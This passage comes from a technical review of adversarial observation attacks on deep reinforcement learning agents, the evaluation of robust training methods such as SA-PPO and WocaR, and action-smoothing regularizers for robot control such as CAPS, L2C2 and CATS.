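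SA-RL, an attack that plans ahead, hurt plain PPO much more than Robust Sarsa did. The agent's return on Ant was 268 under Robust Sarsa and −872 under SA-RL, and on HalfCheetah it was 489 and −660. Robust Sarsa made the robots stop, while SA-RL made them move backwards.

An SA-RL attacker outputs one number for every coordinate of the observation, or 111 numbers on Ant. PA-AD makes the learning problem smaller by splitting the attack in two. A trained network outputs a target action for the agent, which takes only eight numbers on Ant. PA-AD then takes a gradient step to find the observation in the ball that brings the agent's action closest to that target. Unlike SA-RL, PA-AD needs access to the agent's gradients, and a single gradient step may miss the best perturbation.

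A small maze in the 2021 paper shows that a long-horizon attack can succeed even without a neural network to exploit. The agent follows an exact table of the best action in each cell. The adversary can shift the agent's observed position by one cell, and after training it repeatedly leads the agent into a trap. The policy itself is vulnerable because the right action differs between neighbouring cells, so a route that is best without an attack can be dangerous with one.

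### Why maximal action difference is a biased test

SA-PPO penalizes the same quantity that the MAD attack maximizes, over the same perturbation ball. The search version of SA-PPO also uses the same algorithm as MAD, SGLD, to find the maximum. A high return under MAD therefore mainly confirms that training reduced the penalized quantity.

The largest change in action is also not necessarily the most harmful. Suppose one perturbation shifts a knee torque by 0.3 in a direction the robot can easily correct, while another shifts it by 0.1 the other way and makes the robot fall. MAD selects the first, and smoothness training can leave the agent vulnerable to the second if the penalty is already small.

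The widest published test of the smoothness methods under all six attacks is the 2025 comparison by Li and colleagues. They used the official code of each method, trained 17 agents per method, and reported the median performance, with 50 episodes per attack. The perturbation size ε was 0.075 on Hopper, 0.05 on Walker2d, and 0.15 on HalfCheetah and Ant. These are the returns on Walker2d:

| Attack | Plain PPO | SA-PPO | RADIAL-PPO | WocaR-PPO |
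|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 4,628 | 4,907 | 2,170 | 4,347 |
| Critic | 4,584 | 5,029 | 2,063 | 4,342 |
| MAD | 4,507 | 4,833 | 2,316 | 4,373 |
| Robust Sarsa | 1,062 | 2,775 | 1,239 | 3,358 |
| SA-RL | 719 | 3,356 | 426 | 2,385 |
| PA-AD | 336 | 997 | 1,353 | 1,064 |

The MAD attack was weak here as well as biased. It barely reduced even plain PPO's performance, so stopping at MAD would have made PPO look almost as robust as SA-PPO, even though both do badly under PA-AD.

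MAD can overstate or understate the benefit of smoothness training. On HalfCheetah, SA-PPO's lead over plain PPO was 2,841 under MAD but between 1,620 and 1,678 under each of the three stronger attacks. On Ant, the lead was 3,346 under MAD and 5,462 under PA-AD.

### The worst of six attacks

The next table gives the lowest average return under any of the six attacks in the same comparison.

| Task | Plain PPO | SA-PPO | RADIAL-PPO | WocaR-PPO |
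|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 79 | 1,286 | 993 | 1,171 |
| Walker2d | 336 | 997 | 426 | 1,064 |
| HalfCheetah | −213 | 1,443 | 1,327 | 2,270 |
| Ant | −3,107 | 2,355 | 2,364 | 1,830 |

All three methods did better than plain PPO on all four tasks, so smoothness training still helps against strong attacks. But the protection is far from complete. SA-PPO kept 20% to 44% of its clean return, compared with 40% to 92% in the original experiments, which had no learned attacker and used a partly different set of tasks.

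No attack was the strongest in every case. Across the 16 combinations of task and method, SA-RL and PA-AD each did the most damage in seven, and Robust Sarsa did the most in two. On Walker2d, RADIAL-PPO earned three times as much under PA-AD as under SA-RL, while the reverse was true of SA-PPO. If only one of these two attacks had been used, the ranking of the two methods would have depended on which one it was.

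RADIAL-PPO may have been at a disadvantage because its performance on Walker2d depends heavily on the length of training. In another 2025 paper, Li and colleagues trained it for 4 million steps, compared with 2 million for SA-PPO and WocaR-PPO. According to Andam and colleagues, the published WocaR code leaves out the state weight w(s), which is supposed to concentrate the smoothness penalty on critical states. A comparison that uses that code may therefore be testing WocaR without one of its main components.

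### A test with 2,328 attackers

A learned attacker trained with poor settings, such as a bad learning rate, may never find a damaging strategy, in which case the robot looks robust only because the attacker was poorly trained. For the 2021 experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained 30 Robust Sarsa critics and 100 to 200 SA-RL attackers per agent and reported the most damaging of each.

In September 2026, Andam and colleagues went much further. They attacked each agent with 1,296 PA-AD attackers, 600 SA-RL attackers and 432 Robust Sarsa critics, each over 1,000 episodes. They trained all agents for 2 million steps with the same small network. The lowest returns were:

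| Task | SA-PPO | RADIAL-PPO | WocaR-PPO | Advis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,129 | 859 | 596 | 1,569 |
| Walker2d | 401 | 543 | 185 | 2,155 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,796 | 4,028 | −89 | 4,111 |

WocaR-PPO had the highest attacked return on every task in its own paper but the lowest of these four on every task here. However, the network in this test has no memory, whereas the original description of WocaR includes an LSTM. Andam and colleagues also evaluated each method without borrowing the SA-PPO penalty, which earlier work had borrowed. On this evidence, the simple SA-PPO penalty withstands attacks at least as well as its more elaborate successor, and on Hopper and HalfCheetah it also beat two methods that train against a learned attacker.

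Advis, their own method, estimates the return under attack without running an attack. It uses bounds on the network's output to estimate each recorded action's probability under a worst-case perturbation. It then divides each of these probabilities by the original one, multiplies the ratios over successive steps, and weights the recorded returns by the product. If an attack would halve the probability of each of three good actions, the sequence counts an eighth as much. Training then raises the reweighted return or shrinks the gap between it and the clean return. Unlike SA-PPO's penalty, Advis accounts for errors that build up over several steps.

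The large set of attackers was necessary. For each of six defences, the researchers took the 5% of PA-AD settings that did the most damage, about 22 of 432, and found little overlap between the lists. Settings that produce a strong attacker against one defence often fail against another, so tuning an attacker on plain PPO and reusing it everywhere would favour the other methods.

Against one defence, random samples of 7, 14, 28 and 56 Robust Sarsa settings never produced an attack as strong as the best from the full grid, although larger samples came closer. Earlier tests with 30 settings may therefore have missed somewhat stronger attacks. The full evaluation of six methods took about 8,292 processor-hours per task, nearly a year on a single processor, which explains why few groups do it.

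### Brightness, contrast and rotation

All the attacks so far stay inside the perturbation ball and assume an opponent who can alter every observation in real time. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023) tested agents on changes that need no such opponent, including adjusting brightness and contrast, rotating the image by a few degrees, blurring it, shifting it by a pixel or two and adding compression artifacts. These changes were the same for every frame and did not depend on the agent's network.

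Korkmaz compared SA-DQN and RADIAL-DQN with ordinary DQN agents on Atari games, with ten runs per result. Korkmaz measured the share of the achievable score that each agent lost, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

| Change | BankHeist: plain | BankHeist: SA-DQN | BankHeist: RADIAL | Pong: plain | Pong: SA-DQN | Pong: RADIAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.971 | 0.881 | 0.959 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
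| Rotation | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.990 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Compression artifacts | 0.984 | 0.960 | 1.000 | 0.962 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Blur | 0.983 | 0.003 | 0.985 | 1.000 | 0.805 | 0.901 |

These figures do not show that robust training made agents more fragile. Almost every agent's performance collapsed, so most of the differences are tiny. The one large difference favours SA-DQN, which played BankHeist almost normally when the screen was blurred.

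The evidence against robust training comes from a second experiment, which varied the strength of each change. Over a wide range of brightness, contrast, rotation and compression, the robustly trained agents lost more performance than the plain ones. For example, adding between 3.1 and 20 to the brightness of every pixel made the robustly trained agent's performance collapse but had a negligible effect on the plain agent.

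One could reply that these changes lie outside the ball used in training, where the smoothness penalty offers no guarantee. Researchers usually train these agents for changes of one brightness level out of 255. If Korkmaz measured brightness on that scale, as the values suggest, even the smallest brightness shift is about three times too large. A rotation of one or two degrees moves the edges of bright objects onto a dark background, which changes some pixels by far more than one level.

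This reply explains why the agents had no protection, but not why they did worse than agents with no robust training. Korkmaz argues that attacks mostly add fine-grained patterns to the image, and that training against these patterns makes an agent more vulnerable to other kinds of change. The experiment did not isolate this cause.

The brightness result is also hard to reconcile with other tests. SA-DQN trained with bounds kept 98% of its return on BankHeist under a gradient attack limited to 3/255 per pixel, a limit that allows a uniform brightness change of three levels. Either the gradient attack missed a very simple harmful perturbation, or the agents or games differed between the tests.

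Korkmaz also questions whether the ball is the right measure of a small change. Several of the natural changes left the image closer to the original than a standard attack did, according to a score designed to match human perception. In Pong, the distance from the original was 0.61 for the attack, 0.10 for a three-degree rotation and 0.014 for a slight change of perspective. Robustness inside the ball is weak evidence that an agent can handle a tilted camera or evening light.

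Smoothness training can also fail to help against perturbations that stay inside a ball. In a highway driving task, Belaire and colleagues measured returns under the MAD attack of 13.6 for plain PPO, 6.2 for WocaR-PPO and 2.4 for RADIAL-PPO. Plain PPO's result had a standard deviation of almost 20, so its lead is uncertain. Still, the result suggests that findings from four simulated robots may not generalize to other tasks.

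### Why scores from different papers disagree

The table shows SA-PPO's lowest return under attack in each of four papers: Zhang et al. (2021), Liang et al. (2022) on WocaR, the comparison by Li et al. (2025) and the test by Andam et al. (2026).

| Task | 2021 | 2022 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,076 | 856 | 1,286 | 1,129 |
| Walker2d | 2,908 | 1,042 | 997 | 401 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,028 | 2,512 | 1,443 | 3,796 |
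| Ant | 2,511 | −1,296 | 2,355 | – |

The clean returns in the 2021 and 2022 papers are identical on all four tasks, so both groups probably attacked the same agents. If so, the fall on Ant from 2,511 to −1,296 is entirely due to a stronger attack. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) likewise describes early defences as not robust enough against stronger attacks. But on HalfCheetah, the test with the most attackers gave the highest return, so the agents in that test must have been more robust, perhaps because of new code or different tuning.

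Results vary widely between training runs, so Li and colleagues report the median of 17. About half of the agents trained this way would do worse. The median is a fair guide for someone who will train one agent, but someone who can train many and keep the best should expect a better result.

How researchers pick the median agent also matters. Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents per method and ranked them under the four less computationally demanding attacks (random noise, critic, MAD and Robust Sarsa). They then trained SA-RL attackers only against the median agent, which may not be the median under SA-RL. Andam and colleagues trained three agents per setting and chose the settings that did best under the full set of attacks, so their scores benefit somewhat from being selected on the test itself.

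Variation between episodes adds further uncertainty. Under PA-AD on Walker2d, SA-PPO has a mean return of 997 with a standard deviation of 1,152, and WocaR-PPO has a mean of 1,064 with a standard deviation of 999. With 50 episodes each, the gap of 67 has a standard error of about 215, so it is too small to show which method is better. On Ant, SA-PPO and RADIAL-PPO have almost the same worst return, but SA-PPO's returns varied far more between episodes, with a standard deviation of 1,620 compared with 47 for RADIAL-PPO.

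The choice of average can also affect how the scores compare. Andam and colleagues report the interquartile mean, which ignores the best and worst quarters of the episodes. SA-PPO's 401 on Walker2d has a standard deviation of 2,097. An agent that earned 400 in four out of five episodes and 5,500 in the fifth would have nearly the same figures, but its ordinary mean would be 1,420. The 401 may therefore reflect performance no worse than the 997 in the 2025 comparison, which is an ordinary mean.

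Taking the lowest average return across many attackers introduces a bias that makes the agent look weaker than it is. Suppose 200 attackers are equally strong and the return varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 2,000. With 50 episodes per attacker, chance alone would put the lowest average about 780 below the true value. With 1,000 episodes per attacker, the error would shrink to about 170. A large set of attackers therefore requires many episodes per attacker.

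Averaging over attackers instead of taking the minimum can hide failures. In one example from Andam and colleagues, both the mean and the median across 432 attackers were better for an agent that collapsed under some of them than for one that never collapsed. They recommend reporting the average over the most damaging few percent of attackers, a measure called conditional value at risk. On Walker2d, Advis did better than SA-PPO when they averaged over the worst 2% of attackers or fewer, and SA-PPO did better when they included more. SA-PPO's low score on Walker2d therefore comes from a few dozen of the 2,328 attackers.

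Papers also use different perturbation sizes. Belaire and colleagues ran MAD with ε = 0.15 on every robot task. That is three times the usual size on Walker2d, where plain PPO earned 680 rather than the 4,507 it earned in the 2025 comparison. Rankings can still differ when the sizes match. On HalfCheetah, Belaire and colleagues found RADIAL-PPO ahead of WocaR-PPO under MAD, by 4,008 to 3,530, while Li and colleagues found it behind, by 2,961 to 4,543. On Ant, Li and colleagues found RADIAL-PPO ahead, while Belaire and colleagues found it behind.

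*RoAd-RL* (Mohan, Kriegl and Schön, 2026) attributes this confusion to custom code and to differences in attacks, perturbation sizes and metrics, and offers a shared software library to address it. The library measures performance over a range of perturbation sizes, which shows where an agent begins to fail. However, its built-in attacks are all gradient attacks that look only one step ahead, and its built-in defences filter the observations of already trained agents rather than change their training. A common benchmark for smoothness-trained agents would also need learned attackers, tuned separately against each agent.

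## How do robot-control methods make actions smooth?

A controller that performs well in simulation can be useless on a real robot because its commands jitter. *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues, 2020) describes this problem in Neuroflight, a neural-network flight controller for quadrotor drones. Neuroflight followed the pilot's commands well in simulation, but on the real drone its motor signals oscillated so fast that the motors could overheat, and the extra current shortened the flights. Only a handful of the trained networks were fit to fly.

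This jitter can occur even without an attacker or noise. In a toy task by the same group, the agent sees its distance from a target and each action moves it by the chosen amount, so the best action equals the distance. Standard algorithms learned to make almost the largest possible move in one direction or the other and kept overshooting.

Engineers often discourage abrupt actions by subtracting a penalty from the reward. The agent then learns about smoothness only through its estimated values, and the right size of the penalty depends on all the other reward terms. Mysore and colleagues introduced conditioning for action policy smoothness (CAPS), which instead adds the penalty to the policy's training objective, as SA-PPO does.

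### Measuring jitter

The usual smoothness score, also from the CAPS paper, splits the sequence of actions into frequencies with a Fourier transform and computes

Sm = 2/(n · f_s) · Σ Mᵢ · fᵢ

where Mᵢ is the amplitude at frequency fᵢ, n is the number of frequencies and f_s is the number of actions per second. Lower is smoother. A wobble at 40 cycles per second counts ten times as much as an equally large one at 4. Mysore and colleagues describe the score as a weighted mean frequency, but the formula does not divide by the total amplitude, so halving every movement also halves the score.

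A simpler measure is the average size of the change from one action to the next. It has the same value for a steady turn of the steering wheel and a zigzag with equally large steps. An agent that never changes its action gets a perfect zero on both measures, so neither is very informative without the return.

Scores from different papers are not comparable either. Three of the papers discussed here report scores of 0.009, 0.42 and 0.98 for the same algorithm without smoothing on Pendulum, a task of swinging up and balancing a pole.

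### CAPS on a drone

CAPS maximizes

J(π) − λ_T · ‖π(sₜ) − π(sₜ₊₁)‖ − λ_S · ‖π(sₜ) − π(s̄ₜ)‖

averaged over visited states. The temporal penalty, with weight λ_T, compares the actions at two successive states. The spatial penalty, with weight λ_S, compares the action at sₜ with the action at a random neighbour s̄ₜ, which CAPS draws from a Gaussian around sₜ. The width of the Gaussian reflects the expected measurement noise.

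Mysore and colleagues trained ten PPO agents per setting in simulation and flew them on a real drone. They compared the agents with the best Neuroflight network and a PID controller, a standard feedback controller without a neural network. The smoothness scores are multiplied by 1,000.

| Controller | Tracking error in flight (degrees/s) | Current (amperes) | Score in simulation | Score in flight |
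|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 5.01 | 8.07 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Neuroflight | 5.19 | 22.87 | 3.23 | 4.30 |
| PPO, temporal penalty only | 7.82 | 7.59 | 0.056 | 1.10 |
| PPO, spatial penalty only | 14.85 | 4.59 | 0.021 | 0.37 |
| PPO, both (CAPS) | 9.28 | 4.86 | 0.021 | 0.16 |

CAPS used 79% less current than Neuroflight, and all ten of its agents could fly. It followed the pilot's commands less accurately than Neuroflight or the PID controller, although Mysore and colleagues considered the error acceptable. The CAPS agents also trained on a much simpler reward than Neuroflight's, so the comparison between the two doesn't isolate the effect of CAPS.

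With only the temporal penalty, the score was about 20 times worse in flight than in simulation. With only the spatial penalty, the policy transferred somewhat better, but it tracked sluggishly and its motor signals were stuck in distinct bands.

A filter can smooth the motor signals, but it adds a delay that changes how the drone responds, and the network learned to control the drone without that delay. In the toy task, one common type of filter caused a complete loss of control. Training with the filter in place can also fail, because the outcome of an action then depends on earlier actions that the agent does not see.

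CAPS also works with camera images, although adding noise to the pixels is a poor way to simulate a similar state. In *Image-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Autonomous Miniature Racing Car*, Cao, Lee and colleagues (2023) instead created similar states by changing the image's brightness or contrast, blurring it, or rotating and shifting it. They also multiplied both penalties by √(speed × reward), with each factor scaled to between 0 and 1, so that the car could steer sharply when it was moving slowly or earning little reward. In simulation, the share of completed runs rose from 59% to 87% with the penalties and to 95% with the variable weight. On a real track, the car finished 7 of 15 runs without smoothing and 11 of 15 with the full method, though this is a small sample.

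### Random neighbours and worst-case neighbours

The spatial penalty of CAPS differs from SA-DDPG's mainly in how it chooses the neighbouring observation. CAPS draws one at random, which requires only one extra network evaluation per state, whereas SA-DDPG searches for the worst observation in the ball.

Random errors partly cancel out, but an adversary can make them all push the action in the same direction. Suppose an observation has 11 coordinates, as in Hopper, and the action changes by 1 for each unit of change in any of them. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.075 per coordinate typically shifts the action by 0.075 · √11, or about 0.25. An adversary who can move each coordinate by at most 0.075 can shift it by 0.825. With Ant's 111 coordinates, the noise typically shifts the action by about 0.79, and the adversary can shift it by about 8.3.

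For a policy this simple, a larger weight on the random penalty could make up the difference, because both penalties reduce the same slopes. The penalties differ more for irregular policies. If the action jumps in only 1% of the ball, a random neighbour lands there once in 100 draws on average, so most training updates don't penalize the jump. The worst-case penalty counts the jump in full if the search finds it.

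The two approaches also assume different training conditions. *L2C2* (Kobayashi, 2022) points out that SA-MDP training starts from true observations and adds the adversary's changes, whereas a method for real robots has to learn from observations that are already noisy.

### L2C2: neighbours that depend on the next state

The Gaussian in CAPS has the same width everywhere, which may be too wide for one task and too narrow for another. The temporal penalty also links each action to the next along the whole trajectory, and if it is too strong the agent settles on one constant action. L2C2 (locally Lipschitz continuous constraint) addresses both faults by drawing the neighbour

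s̃ = s + u · (s′ − s)

where s′ is the next state and u is a separate random number between −1 and 1 for each coordinate. If a joint angle moves from 0.30 to 0.34 while its speed stays the same, the neighbour's angle lies between 0.26 and 0.34 and its speed does not change. The neighbourhood is therefore large during fast movements. When the robot stands still, it shrinks to roughly the size of the sensor noise.

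L2C2 also gives close neighbours up to 100 times as much weight as distant ones, so the policy can still act differently at s′. It applies a weaker penalty to smooth the value function, but removing that penalty made little difference in the experiments.

Kobayashi trained 18 agents per method on four simulated tasks with noisy observations. The table shows the return before the slash and the average change between successive actions after it.

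| Task | No smoothing | CAPS | L2C2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum swing-up | 650 / 0.084 | 240 / 0.026 | 694 / 0.075 |
| Reacher | 14.7 / 0.132 | −1.6 / 0.003 | 15.4 / 0.096 |
| Hopper | 1,562 / 0.157 | 762 / 0.004 | 2,092 / 0.174 |
| Ant | 2,724 / 0.635 | 911 / 0.002 | 2,763 / 0.531 |

The CAPS agents hardly changed their actions, which is the failure L2C2 is meant to prevent. However, Kobayashi took the CAPS weights from its published code and used them with a different training algorithm. Later comparisons with other settings did not find this failure. L2C2 preserved the return but reduced action changes by only 11% to 27% on three tasks, and on Hopper they grew.

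### Grad-CAPS: penalizing changes of direction

A temporal penalty on the size of each change also discourages large, steady movements. Lee, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning*, replaced it with a penalty on changes in the rate of change:

‖(aₜ₊₁ − aₜ) − (aₜ − aₜ₋₁)‖

The action sequences 0, 1, 2, 3 and 0, 1, 0, 1 both change by 1 at each step, so the temporal penalty of CAPS is the same for both. Under Grad-CAPS, the first has a penalty of 0 and the second has a penalty of 2 at each interior step. Grad-CAPS has no spatial penalty.

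An agent could still lower this penalty by shrinking all its movements. Lee and colleagues therefore wanted to divide it by the displacement aₜ₊₁ − aₜ₋₁, which is small for a zigzag and large for steady motion. To avoid dividing by nearly zero, they instead multiply the penalty by tanh(1/displacement). If actions range from −1 to 1, the displacement is at most 2 and this factor stays between 0.46 and 1, so the correction has little effect in many standard tasks.

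CAPS and Grad-CAPS were both tested with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that rewards the policy for keeping some randomness in its actions. On HalfCheetah, CAPS reduced the average action change by 39% but also lowered the return from 13,060 to 10,126. Grad-CAPS kept the return at 13,092 but reduced the changes by only 10%. On Humanoid, Grad-CAPS reduced the changes by 34% and slightly raised the return.

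The methods' ranking can reverse with other tasks and weights. In the humanoid control experiments of *Athena-WBC* (2026), Grad-CAPS suppressed fast action changes more consistently, while CAPS tracked most accurately.

### Aligning actions with a prediction

CAPS and L2C2 both generate artificial neighbouring states, so they may encourage similar actions in states that the robot could never reach. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (Kwak and Hwang, January 2026) proposed ASAP, a method that uses only recorded transitions and treats two states as similar if both could have followed from the same previous state.

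ASAP adds a second output to the policy network and trains it to predict the next action from the current state. Since several next states are possible, the best prediction is the average action over them. One penalty pulls the actual action towards the prediction made one step earlier, and another discourages zigzags as Grad-CAPS does. In a simulator with deterministic physics and no sensor noise, the possible next states differ only because the policy's actions are random during training, so they may vary little in the directions where a real sensor would err.

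Across six simulated tasks, ASAP lowered the smoothness score by an average of 43% with PPO and 28% with SAC. With PPO, the return rose from 2,654 to 3,128 on Walker2d and fell from 2,902 to 2,691 on Hopper. To isolate the effect of the neighbours, Kwak and Hwang kept the zigzag penalty on Walker2d and varied only the spatial penalty. The smoothness score was 0.541 with no spatial penalty, 0.519 with the one from L2C2, 0.467 with the one from CAPS and 0.345 with the one from ASAP.

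In a more realistic simulation of a robot arm reaching for a target, ASAP reduced the average distance to the target from 0.90 to 0.62 cm. When the arm had to lift a cube, the score fell by 60%, but returns varied about twice as much as with plain PPO. Kwak and Hwang suspect that smoothing restricted exploration in some runs. They also warn that strong observation noise enlarges the set of similar states and can weaken the method.

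### Changing the critic or the update

All these penalties compete with the training signal from the critic. Lee, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing the Q-Gradient Field for Policy Smoothness in Actor-Critic Methods*, argue that this signal is the real source of jitter. If the best action a\* lies inside the allowed range and Q has a clear peak there, then

Lipschitz constant of a\* ≤ M/μ

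where M limits how fast the slope of Q with respect to the action changes with the state, and μ is the smallest curvature of Q at the peak. For Q(s, a) = −½μ(a − ks)², the best action is ks, M is μk and the bound is exactly k. Simply flattening the critic reduces M and μ together and may leave the best action just as sensitive.

PAVE reduces M while preserving the curvature, and it smooths actions about as well as penalties on the policy do. The bound motivates the method but guarantees little, since an ordinary critic had the required curvature in only 14% to 47% of visited states. PAVE raised that share to between 64% and 100%.

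*DAMPER* (Ko, Goo and Hong, 2026) keeps the temporal penalty but changes how training combines its gradient with the critic's. If the two gradients conflict, DAMPER removes the part of the smoothness gradient that opposes the critic's. For example, if the critic's gradient is (1, 0) and the smoothness gradient is (−0.5, 0.5), the smoothness gradient becomes (0, 0.5). DAMPER then adjusts the length of the smoothness gradient relative to the critic's, so that smoothing is neither negligible nor dominant.

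With TD3, a refinement of DDPG that uses two critics, DAMPER reduced the smoothness score on Walker2d from 1.94 to 0.35, while CAPS, L2C2, Grad-CAPS and ASAP reduced it only to between 1.41 and 1.87. But DAMPER's return was lower than plain TD3's on both Walker2d and Hopper. DAMPER's proof covers only a single small step with the critic held fixed, so it doesn't rule out a loss in actual return.

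### Why L2C2 smoothed too little

Several humanoid robot projects had replaced L2C2 with a simplified version because the original was cumbersome and achieved little. *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (Kobayashi and Yamanaka, June 2026) traced this weakness to three implementation details.

L2C2 gives extra weight to close neighbours. To measure a neighbour's distance, it divides each coordinate's move by that coordinate's change in one step and takes the largest ratio. With 11 random coordinates, this distance averages 11/12 of the maximum, so almost every neighbour counts as distant. A typical weight is then only about 0.011 on L2C2's original scale from 0.01 to 1. L2C2-v2 fixes this by raising the distance to a power that depends on the number of coordinates, which brings the average weight to about 0.1.

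L2C2 measured the change between action distributions with the squared Hellinger distance, which never exceeds 1 and hardly increases once the two distributions barely overlap. For two Gaussians of equal width, its slope is more than 20,000 times smaller when the means are ten standard deviations apart than when they are one apart, so the most abrupt changes produced almost no correction. L2C2-v2 instead uses KL divergence, whose slope keeps growing as the means move apart.

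The original L2C2 also averaged the penalty over all states in a batch, so states that were already smooth counted as much as the rest. L2C2-v2 gives more weight to states with a large penalty, much as CAR-DQN emphasizes transitions with large errors. This makes the penalty closer to a worst case over states, but each state's neighbour is still chosen at random.

Kobayashi and Yamanaka tested the repairs on three simulated tasks with two algorithms, using 20 training runs per setting and adding Gaussian noise to the observations at test time. L2C2-v2 made the actions smoother in all six combinations of task and algorithm and improved the return in five, the exception being one of the two on Hopper. Adding only one repair to the original method hardly helped, but performance clearly got worse when one was removed from the full version. The distance weighting mattered least. Results were less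 favourable in a separate test on Ant, because stronger smoothing slowed the robot down.

The researchers then trained controllers for the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, with and without the L2C2-v2 smoothness penalty. In ten trials, the robot had to move or turn in six directions, with short pauses in between. Although the reward already included terms for smooth motion, adding the penalty lowered joint speeds and torques, reduced mechanical work and softened footfalls, while the robot followed commands about as accurately. When the researchers removed the pauses and doubled the sideways speed, the robot fell over without the penalty but stayed upright with it.

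### CATS: a temporal penalty alone

*Revisiting Temporal Regularization for Smooth Control in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026) challenges the assumption that a controller needs a separate spatial penalty to cope with noise. Its method, CATS, penalizes only the squared change between the actions at successive states, with a weight that rises linearly from zero to λ over training.

Suppose two states u and v can both lead to the same next state s′. The temporal penalty pulls the actions at u and at v towards the action at s′, and so towards each other. Let L_T be the average temporal penalty and L_S the average squared difference between the actions at two states that share a next state. Then

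L_S ≤ 2 · L_T

The mean squared difference between two independent draws is twice their variance, and the variance is at most the mean squared distance from any fixed point, which here is the action at s′. The bound implies smoothness between nearby states only if those states often share next states. The researchers assume this and then test it.

CATS lowered the smoothness score by an average of 63% with PPO and SAC on five tasks, with ten training runs each. The noise test added a uniformly random error to each coordinate, up to half of that coordinate's usual standard deviation. The table shows the return without noise before the slash and with the strongest noise after it.

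| Method | Hopper, PPO | Hopper, SAC | Walker2d, PPO | Walker2d, SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No smoothing | 2,658 / 1,343 | 2,656 / 1,114 | 3,510 / 1,652 | 4,189 / 2,902 |
| CAPS | 2,440 / 1,500 | 2,856 / 1,063 | 3,626 / 2,398 | 4,651 / 3,082 |
| L2C2 | 2,704 / 1,404 | 2,965 / 1,233 | 3,342 / 1,554 | 4,413 / 3,492 |
| ASAP | 2,780 / 1,343 | 3,014 / 1,427 | 3,754 / 2,079 | 4,466 / 2,987 |
| CATS | 3,002 / 1,743 | 3,046 / 1,846 | 4,071 / 2,427 | 4,714 / 3,583 |

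CATS kept between 58% and 76% of its return under the strongest noise, compared with 42% to 69% for the agents without smoothing. Part of its lead was already there without noise. The researchers also tuned CATS for these tasks but used existing settings for the other three methods, which may have helped CATS.

The researchers found clearer support for the claim about noise when they perturbed the observations and measured how much the actions changed. With CATS, the actions changed about as little as with several methods that have an explicit spatial penalty, except with SAC on LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing task. Under strong smoothing on Hopper and Walker2d, the temporal penalty also preserved more return than the spatial penalty of CAPS. With SAC on Ant, gradually increasing the penalty weight gave a return of 4,251, compared with 2,572 when the full weight was used from the start.

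In a test on a real Franka robot arm, the gripper had to stay within 10 cm of a target for one second. Plain PPO succeeded for 3 of 36 targets, CAPS for 18 and CATS for 26, although all three had succeeded every time in simulation. When the limit was 5 cm, CATS succeeded for 6 targets and CAPS for none. When the arm had to place a cube, CAPS succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, CATS in 5 and PPO in 4.

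The drone results suggest the opposite, since the temporal penalty alone produced much more jitter in flight than the two penalties together. That experiment did not increase the weight gradually, and the drone's nearby states may share fewer next states. CATS acknowledges that limited overlap weakens the effect. Adding noise to the next state in the penalty made the policy less sensitive but also lowered the return.

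### Noise tests and attacks

The experiments with CAPS, L2C2, Grad-CAPS, ASAP and CATS used random noise, real hardware or changed commands, but none searched for a harmful observation or trained an attacker. Random noise is a much weaker test, as the early results for plain PPO on Hopper with ε = 0.075 showed, so a policy that withstands it may still fail under a smaller attack. In the CATS experiments, plain PPO lost 49% of its return on the same task under random noise almost seven times as large, in roughly comparable units.

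Lower sensitivity to noise should still offer some protection against attacks, because the policy's actions change less when its input is perturbed, but the amount of protection is hard to predict. The bound behind CATS is an average over states that the agent visits, while an adversary can present combinations of positions and speeds that never occur in training. L2C2 also misses some perturbations, because it never perturbs a coordinate that did not change during the step. CAPS samples random neighbours that can lie in any direction, but they rarely lie in the worst one.

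An attack can succeed even when the smoothness score is low. If an attacker makes a drone's tilt sensor read two degrees too high at every step, the motor commands can be perfectly smooth while the drone drifts off course. In the quadruped test, the sudden commands were real and the robot was supposed to follow them, so the test did not measure whether a robot can avoid reacting to false changes, as it must under attack.

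## Does a Lipschitz limit on the policy network give the same protection?

A Lipschitz limit on the policy network covers every possible observation, including combinations that only an attacker would produce, whereas a smoothness penalty acts only on the states an agent visits during training. The limit also requires no search for the worst perturbation. But it applies even in states where a good policy has to react sharply, and Kwak and Hwang note that a single global constant can therefore rule out the best policy. Some Lipschitz methods also encourage a low constant without guaranteeing one.

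### From a Lipschitz constant to a change in action

The value of a Lipschitz constant depends on how one measures distance. *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2024) uses Euclidean length, or the ℓ2 norm. If an adversary moves each of n coordinates by ε, the perturbation has length ε·√n, so a network with Lipschitz constant L changes its action by at most L · ε · √n.

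Hopper's observation has 11 coordinates, so with ε = 0.075 the action can move by up to 0.25·L. Humanoid's has 376, so with the same ε the action can move by up to 1.45·L. The Humanoid network would need a Lipschitz constant almost six times smaller for the same guarantee.

Part of this gap comes from the choice of norm. Suppose one controller adds up all 11 coordinates of Hopper's observation and another outputs only the first coordinate. Their ℓ2 constants are √11 and 1, so the formula bounds their output shifts at 0.825 and 0.25. The first bound is exact, but the second controller's output can shift by at most 0.075. The perturbation ball is defined in the ℓ∞ norm, which measures a perturbation by its largest coordinate. In that norm the constants are 11 and 1, and the bound L · ε is exact for both controllers. An ℓ2 limit can overstate the worst shift by a factor of up to √n, which is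 about 19 on Humanoid and 84 for an image of 84 × 84 pixels.

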